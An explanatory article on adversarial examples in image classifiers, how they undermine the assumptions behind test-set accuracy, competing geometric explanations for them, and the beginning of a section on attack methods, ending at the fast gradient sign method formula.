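# Adversarial examples and the integrity of test data in machine learning evaluation

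## What does a test set promise, and what is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses one of a panda. The network labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, although the two look the same to a person.

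Most researchers study adversarial examples as a security problem or as a clue to what neural networks learn, but these inputs are also a problem for measurement. Nearly every claim about a model's quality relies on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate how often the model will be right on new inputs. That estimate depends on assumptions about where the test inputs came from, and deliberately altered inputs violate those assumptions.

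### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of pixel values. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers and f(x) is "frog", "truck" or one of eight other labels. A neural network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

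The scores depend on the network's parameters, θ, and training is the process of finding good values for them. The developer picks a loss function J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 90%, and 2.3 if it is 10%. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters (how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved a little) and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

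Back-propagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the network's layers. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, trace the chain back to the input. Ordinary training doesn't use this last step because it leaves the data unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input x gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would make the network do worse. An attacker can therefore change the pixels in those directions without altering the parameters.

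### What 10,000 test images can establish

A low loss on the training examples proves little about how well a model will do on new data, because a large network can memorise the examples. Developers therefore split their data into training data, which they use to train the model, and test data, which they use to evaluate the finished model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" of machine learning. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly.

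We can use the number of test examples a model gets right to estimate its accuracy on inputs that nobody has collected yet. Suppose the inputs of interest, with their labels, follow some probability distribution D, and the model is right on a fraction p of it. Nobody can observe p directly, but we can score each test example 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. An example drawn from D has an expected score of exactly p, so if the whole test set is drawn from D, its expected average score is also p. Statisticians call this average an unbiased estimate of p.

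The argument depends on three assumptions. The test examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs one cares about. Their labels must be correct, because the developer counts agreement with the recorded labels. And the model must be independent of the test set, meaning that the test examples did not influence which model the developer tested. Otherwise p is no longer a fixed number that the examples estimate, because the examples helped to determine it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states as a theorem that if the test points are independent draws from D, and independent of the training data, then with high probability the test error is close to the true error. Applying the theorem requires no knowledge of how the network works inside, which is much of its appeal.

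If the examples are also independent of one another, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of test examples. For a model that scores 94% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 of a percentage point. The 95% interval, two standard errors either way, is roughly 93.5% to 94.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, and warns that the true standard error can be more than three times what this formula gives when the questions come in related groups.

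The calculation also relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many draws approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it below a few hundred items, far fewer than the 10,000 here. Hoeffding's inequality, which the earlier theorem is based on, avoids this approximation but is much cruder. For 10,000 images, it allows an error of about 1.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, whatever the accuracy.

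If someone alters 100 of the 10,000 images, and the model goes from getting all 100 right to getting all 100 wrong, the number of correct answers falls from 9,400 to 9,300 and the score from 94% to 93%. That drop is more than four standard errors, yet the reported error bar barely changes, because the formula accounts only for random sampling. A bigger test set wouldn't help. With a million images, the standard error shrinks to 0.024 points, but altering 1% of them can still lower the score by a full point.

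### From spam filters to image networks

Spammers were altering inputs in this way before researchers had a name for it. The filters of the early 2000s judged a message by its words, so spammers padded their messages with innocent ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a formal game. Their adversary may change spam messages in the test set, with a penalty for each change, but may not change the training set. They tested the game on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams. Once the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, slightly worse than delivering everything. A filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed to account for the padding missed 93.

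That adversary knew every parameter of the filter, which is a generous assumption. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, assumed the spammer knew less. A spammer who could send trial messages and see which ones got through could get half of the blocked spam past the filter by adding about 30 words. Without that feedback, a spammer with a well-chosen word list could do the same with 150 words or fewer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date adversarial machine learning from this spam work and object to the many later papers that say it began in 2014.

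The early filters were linear, meaning they added up one weight per word. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this when they reported that the most aggressive attack they could devise got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for this one, so its failure did not show how the detector would perform against stronger attacks.

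A stronger attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 but was posted later. Šrndić and Laskov were among its co-authors. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's own score. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add content. Five to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't see the detector, and trained a stand-in on 100 files instead, did nearly as well. Neural networks seemed harder to evade at first, but mostly because their gradient was close to zero over large regions, where the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that steered the search towards legitimate files, which allowed it to continue.

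In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied what image networks had learned by looking for the smallest change to an image that would change how a network classified it. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the object or its background to change visibly. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and a well-known image network classified a series of unrelated photographs, once altered, as ostriches. The team named these altered inputs "adversarial examples".

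Szegedy and colleagues' figures for handwritten digits show how poorly ordinary testing detects adversarial examples. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Altering its training images by an average of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced its accuracy on them to zero. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors, and even when the noise made the digits hard for people to read, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The misclassified inputs are therefore very close to correctly classified ones, but random sampling will hardly ever find them, however many samples are drawn. The 1.64% was a fair estimate of the error rate on naturally occurring digits, but not on inputs that an attacker had searched for.

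### Norms and budgets

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". To make that exact, take an input x that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is x + δ, where

f(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ. Serban and colleagues list three in common use. The ℓ0 measure counts how many pixels differ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so under this norm an attacker can change every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε.

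On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8 gives a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn one black pixel white, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the size of the budget.

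In a test, δ is kept small so that the label stays true. If someone painted a truck over the frog, "truck" would be a correct answer. With a small enough δ, the evaluator can assume that x + δ still shows what x showed, and can go on using y as the correct answer. Two objections to requiring small changes seem right as points about security. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, because an input that only just crosses the line between two classes is easy to counter by adjusting the threshold, and a real attacker would rather make the largest change allowed and have the input misclassified with confidence. Serban and colleagues add that in many systems no human looks at the input, so the attacker gains little from hiding the change.

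The budget also defines a second score, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It equals clean accuracy when the budget ε is zero, and it cannot rise as ε grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting robust accuracy across a range of budgets, because a model that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs may be less accurate under attack.

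Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so there can be about 10^3780 possible images around a single photograph. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. One successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak, as it did for the PDF detector. Robust accuracy measured this way can therefore be too high but never too low.

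### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Robust accuracy also depends on a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio and Roli distinguish between attackers who want particular inputs to evade detection while the system otherwise works normally and attackers who want to make the system unusable for everyone. An attacker may also aim for any wrong label or for a specific one.

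Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has at most its outputs, and grey-box cases fall in between. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of images it was trained on. Evaluators usually assume white-box access because they want to know the worst case.

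Attacks can be divided by what the attacker is able to change. Evasion alters inputs at test time and leaves the trained model unchanged. Everything described so far, including adversarial examples, is evasion. Poisoning corrupts the training data in order to produce a faulty model. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. A clean test set would reveal poisoning this crude, because the poisoned filter does badly on ordinary mail. It would probably miss a backdoor, a form of poisoning that makes the model fail only on inputs carrying the attacker's chosen marker.

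It also matters who gets deceived. A doctored message that reaches a working spam filter harms the people who rely on the filter, but adding the same message to a test set without disclosing it misleads anyone who reads the score.

### Three ways a test can lose its integrity

Each of the three assumptions behind an unbiased score can fail, and the damage looks different in each case.

Someone with access to the test images can lower a good model's score by changing a few of them into adversarial examples. The same person could raise a bad model's score by slightly altering images it misclassifies until it classifies them correctly. These altered images are called hypocritical examples. The 94% model makes 600 errors, so correcting 100 of them this way would raise its accuracy to 95%.

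The model and the test data can stop being independent even if nobody alters an image. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how this ordinarily happens. A developer tries many models on the same test set, keeps the one with the fewest errors, and reports its score as if the test set had not been used to choose it. If 100 models are all truly 94% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, the best of them will score about 94.6% by luck alone. Popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

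The labels can also be false. Lowd and Meek took theirs from Hotmail users who had volunteered to mark messages as spam or legitimate. Users mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, and some disagree about what spam is. Lowd and Meek judged that the raw error rates on their 10,000 test messages were not meaningful, and instead compared how much spam each filter missed when both wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail. A perturbation can also make a label false if it changes what a picture shows while the recorded label stays the same.

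## Why can a small change carry an input across a decision boundary?

A perturbation changes a model's answer by moving the input across a decision boundary, a surface in input space where the predicted class changes. The extent to which editing test images can alter a score therefore depends on how far those images lie from the boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance has an exact formula.

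### The distance in a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b for an image x, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by the same amount for every image, w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most ε, which is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm. To raise the score the most, the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or in the opposite direction to lower it. The score then changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The predicted class flips once this change exceeds |f(x)|, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. With an ℓ2 limit, the best direction is along w, and the distance is |f(x)|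 / ‖w‖₂. In general, the distance is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value w·δ can reach when δ has size 1 in the norm used for the limit.

Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so the worst perturbation moves the score by 30.72 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If each change were up or down at random with equal probability, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. The worst perturbation has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one, even though both change every input by the same amount.

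An image with a score of 0.5 would cross this boundary if every value moved by just over 4 of the 255 levels in the right direction. Changes with random signs would typically have to be about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly the whole way from black to white, to have the same effect. This is why random noise had so little effect on the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues.

With ten classes, the relevant score is the gap between the top class and a rival, and the relevant distance is to the nearest of the nine boundaries. Close to a given image, the gradient of this gap can replace w, even though a neural network isn't linear. The formula then estimates the distance, and some attacks refine this estimate step by step.

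### What errors in noise reveal about distance

Random noise makes a poor attack, but an evaluator can use the few errors it causes to estimate how close the boundary is. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy copy is an error when this number exceeds the distance d. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and solving for the distance gives

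d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. This noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. A model can therefore classify the image correctly after 99% of random changes of this length and still have an error more than 20 times closer to the original image.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked this relation on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes repeated gradient steps, to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples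 are no closer to the original images than we should expect from a network's performance in noise.

The formula doesn't include clean accuracy. The rate μ describes the surroundings of one image, and an ordinary test set checks only the image itself. A network can even improve on the test set while its decision boundary moves closer to the images. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the average distance to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each pass through the training data. The distance rose sharply after the first pass and then shrank, including while the test error was still falling. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones.

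Testing with noise can rule out a decision boundary only within a limited distance of the input. Suppose an evaluator tries 10,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 0.03%, so a flat boundary would be at least 0.34 away. A flat boundary 0.5 away would cause about one error in 3.5 million copies, and one at a distance of 1 would cause fewer than one in 10²³, which is too rare to confirm by sampling.

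All of this assumes that the boundary is flat. If it curves around the image like a shell, errors in noise can be common even though none is very close to the image. If the error region is a thin spike pointing at the image, noise will almost never hit it, and the formula will greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues found departures in both directions. A CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training, had errors farther away than predicted. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189, which is fairly good agreement. But an attack free to choose any class changed the classification to indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance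 of 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network would have classified 38% of the noisy copies as indris.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, looked for curvature more directly. They measured the largest noise scale at which 70% of an image's noisy copies keep its predicted class. For one ImageNet network, this averaged 0.0146 for photographs of goldfinches and 0.0011 for adversarial images made from them. Part of that gap may arise only because the adversarial images sit just past the boundary. But on a straight path from a goldfinch to its adversarial copy, this noise scale dropped abruptly where the predicted class changed, whereas it would be about the same on either side of a flat boundary. The drop suggests that the adversarial class occupies a narrow region with the original class curving around it. Mickisch and colleagues cite earlier work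 that found boundaries flat in most directions and curved in a few. That would reconcile this result with the good fit in noise, since noise mostly samples the flat directions.

### Is linearity enough?

The formulas show how a small change can have a large effect on the score, but not why training produces boundaries so close to the data. Researchers still disagree about the reason.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this mostly to linearity. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn, which grows with n even if ε stays the same. Neural networks consist largely of nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, so they should share this weakness. In the researchers' experiments, moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and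 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A similar single step, based on the signs of the gradient, made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of digits.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Multiplying the number of pixels by about 50 therefore gave the attacker no advantage.

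They also built a problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. By the distance formula, an attacker has to change every pixel on the right by 0.5, whatever the image size. That turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't tell which class the image belonged to either.

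This objection seems right. A linear model is fragile when it puts large weights on pixels, or combinations of pixels, that differ little between the classes. Linearity then lets many small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why the model learned those weights.

### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that photographs fill very little of image space. Most arrays of pixel values look like static, and the realistic ones lie near a much thinner set, which researchers call the data manifold. Training determines where the boundary crosses the manifold, but there are no examples to constrain the boundary away from the manifold, so it can tilt until it almost touches the data.

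Suppose a classifier has two input features, x₁ and x₂. Every example in one class has x₁ = 1, every example in the other has x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always 0. Because x₂ never varies, the score x₁ + kx₂ separates the classes perfectly for any k. But the distance from each example to the decision boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 1 when k = 0 and about 0.1 when k = 10. Both models would have perfect accuracy on any test set drawn from these classes, so the test could not distinguish them.

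Real data varies slightly in the neglected directions, and a model can use this variation to fit quirks of its training examples. Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear classifiers by varying the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Strong regularisation kept the boundary nearly upright, so it took larger perturbations to fool the classifier. When regularisation was very weak, the classifier overfitted the training data by tilting its boundary, and tiny perturbations could fool it.

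Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, similarly argue that, in deep networks, the thinner the manifold is compared with the space around it, the more directions lead off it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide the clearest experimental support. They used an artificial vision task with a known true boundary between the classes and enough training data to approximate an infinite supply. The remaining test errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images that people also find hard, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When the attacker had to stay on the manifold, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest were again mostly hard cases near the true boundary.

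The same experiment counts against overfitting as the cause, because a model with nearly unlimited data has little to overfit. Mickisch and colleagues found that boundaries approach the images while test error is still falling, which also counts against overfitting. Both results are consistent with an unconstrained boundary, but the mechanism that Tanay and Griffin proposed for the tilt probably doesn't apply to large networks. *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, a later geometric account, notes that their mathematics covers only the linear case. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

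### Crowding in high dimensions

Other explanations don't depend on anything unusual about training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region containing even a small share of the points is close to nearly all the others, a property called concentration of measure. So if a classifier gets even a small share of inputs wrong, most inputs are close to one that it gets wrong.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to make this precise for noisy images. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before, but it is now an upper limit on the median distance to an error for error regions of any shape, and a flat boundary reaches it. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had pushed errors farther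 away mainly by making the network better at classifying noisy images.

The theorem applies to noisy copies, but a model's robust accuracy depends on the photographs themselves. Theorems about photographs would need a formula for their distribution, which nobody has. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found that most of the formal results assume simple artificial distributions. The theorem also doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable, since a classifier with practically no errors in noise could avoid them. The question then becomes why networks make mistakes on noisy images that people find easy.

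### Patterns that predict but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network may be picking up real patterns in the data, whereas the explanations so far treat adversarial examples as a defect. They call any pattern that helps predict the label a feature. A feature is non-robust if it helps on ordinary images but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong label. People don't notice these patterns, but training only for accuracy does nothing to stop a network from using them.

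In their main experiment, they altered training images so that a network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, and recorded that class as the label. To a person, the data set then looked mislabelled, with frogs labelled "truck", for example. They trained a new network on it, and that network generalised to ordinary images with correct labels. The visible content of the training images couldn't have taught it this, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that go with the new labels in ordinary images too.

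*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the data set. In the first, the wrong labels were random, so the visible content did not predict them. In the second, each true class always received the same wrong label. The visible content therefore predicted the recorded labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify normal test images. Even the network trained on this second version generalised to normal test images.

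Non-robust features make test scores harder to interpret. They occur in the test images as well as the training images, because both come from the same source, so a network that relies on them loses no accuracy on the test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that these features can account for much, if not all, of the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10. It also argues that many of them are less strange than they seem, because they respond to small patterns that are entangled with the larger shapes people use.

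The experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights and don't add or remove any predictive feature. The proportion of each kind matters for defence because a developer could in principle repair a blind spot without lowering clean accuracy, but giving up a predictive feature does lower it.

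### Features that share neurons

In 2025 two groups proposed superposition inside the network as a cause. In superposition, a layer with 384 neurons can represent far more than 384 features because each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron activity, and the directions are not all perpendicular. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, of length 1. Projecting the layer's activity onto vⱼ to read feature j gives aⱼ plus interference, the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active and the interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many features chosen so that their interference adds up.

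Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a small network whose layer was too narrow for its classes. Each input was a list of numbers, each number counting as evidence for one class, and the true label was the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and the perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

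The account also explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to work on another. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% without such correlations.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final step of a CIFAR-10 network and measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the classes it didn't target. When the layer had two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one per class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Superposition among the final classes therefore explains little about the attacks on the more accurate network, although features in earlier layers may still interfere.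 The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. For a real ImageNet network, they had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time, and it should do worse when more features overlap. It did better on adversarially trained networks, a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones, 351 against 126 in the last group of layers. But Gorton and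 Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise points out that the deep-network evidence of Stevinson and colleagues is correlational.

### How much of image space does a network call a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. If the manifold for "cat" fills most of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

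To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They use the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" to take a step that increases that probability, then clip any pixel value outside the allowed range. They repeat this until the probability passes 90% and keep the resulting image. Then they start again from fresh noise.

They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it spreads equally over 3,072 directions. The second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy,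 the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For photographs of a single class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the neighbour estimate about 20.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on ImageNet and on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The participation ratios were:

| Network | Values per image | Images the network accepts | Photographs |
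|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP's figure was just as high when the caption was gibberish. The samples from the ordinary networks and CLIP look like static to people.

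A toy model connects dimension to distance. Suppose the accepted set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube, with root-mean-square radius R. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term arises because the squared difference between two random points in the cube averages 1/6 per coordinate, and the full distance has to be covered only in the D − d directions that the ellipsoid does not span. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

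The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Most were adversarially trained. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random starting points. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer", and the sets for these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

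The sampling method limits what can be concluded from the dimensions. Each search stops as soon as the network is 90% confident. If an accepted image lies close to every starting point, the samples are little more than the starting noise, and uniform noise has a participation ratio near 3,072 for any network. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect how short the searches were. Dimension and distance would then also be correlated, because both would depend on how far the search had to move. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs and got similar but slightly smaller values, which supports the distances more than the dimensions.

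Another problem is that the definition, taken strictly, makes the set full-dimensional for every network, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image above the 90% threshold has a small ball of accepted images around it, in all 3,072 directions. The reported numbers therefore describe how the samples spread out. The images that a person would accept as a cat are also full-dimensional, because a person still sees a cat after faint static is added, so the comparison with photographs is between everything a network accepts and a small selection of what people accept. The mismatch is worse for CLIP, because the similarity threshold was 0.6 and ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against simple captions.

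The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational. Nobody trained them to have smaller sets, and the search tends to travel farther in a network that resists perturbations, so robustness could cause the low dimension. One of the networks had 43% robust accuracy although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a large gain in robustness doesn't require a low dimension. The toy formula doesn't fit the claim closely either, since reducing the dimension from 250 to 20 would raise the squared distance only from 470 to 509, which is hardly enough to explain why the best networks remain so much easier to fool than people. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks that use gradient masking, which hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. In each of two networks, the search failed for one class.

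It seems well established that almost any random image is close to one that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat. It is not known whether shrinking the set of images that a network confidently classifies as cats would make the network robust. The obvious test would be to train networks to have a smaller set, without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack them.

### Do robust classifiers categorise as people do?

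If networks are fragile because they accept images that people wouldn't, we might expect robust networks to categorise more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

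Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, about what guessing would achieve. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The chance-level result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the two classifiers always disagree on a picture. Exactly one of them therefore matches each human choice, and the average over the four has to be 50%. A classifier that labeled the pictures as people do could still have scored about 86%, with the others below 50%, but none of the four did.

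Seventeen other robust classifiers played no part in making the pictures, so their results don't have this built-in average. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers among them showed no sign of agreeing with people more. This is weak evidence against a link, because all 17 came from the top of the leaderboard and so small a sample could easily miss a moderate correlation. Still, the results don't support the idea that classifiers' categories become more human-like as they improve on robustness benchmarks.

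Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of its training images, here 4/255 per pixel value. It doesn't directly constrain where the boundary runs farther out. Evaluators likewise measure robust accuracy only within the budget around each test image. A network can therefore score well even if people would draw the boundary between lions and golden retrievers somewhere else.

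## How are adversarial examples made?

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches the neighbourhood of an image for a point that the model gets wrong. There are two common ways to set up the search. The attacker can fix the budget ε and look for the change δ that raises the loss most:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Or the attacker can insist on an error and look for the smallest change that causes one:

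minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Either way, the pixel values have to stay in the valid range. For a large network, the attacker can only approximate the solution. Attacks differ mainly in how they approximate it and in what the attacker has to know.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues works with a fixed budget and treats the loss as if it were linear around x. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

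x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

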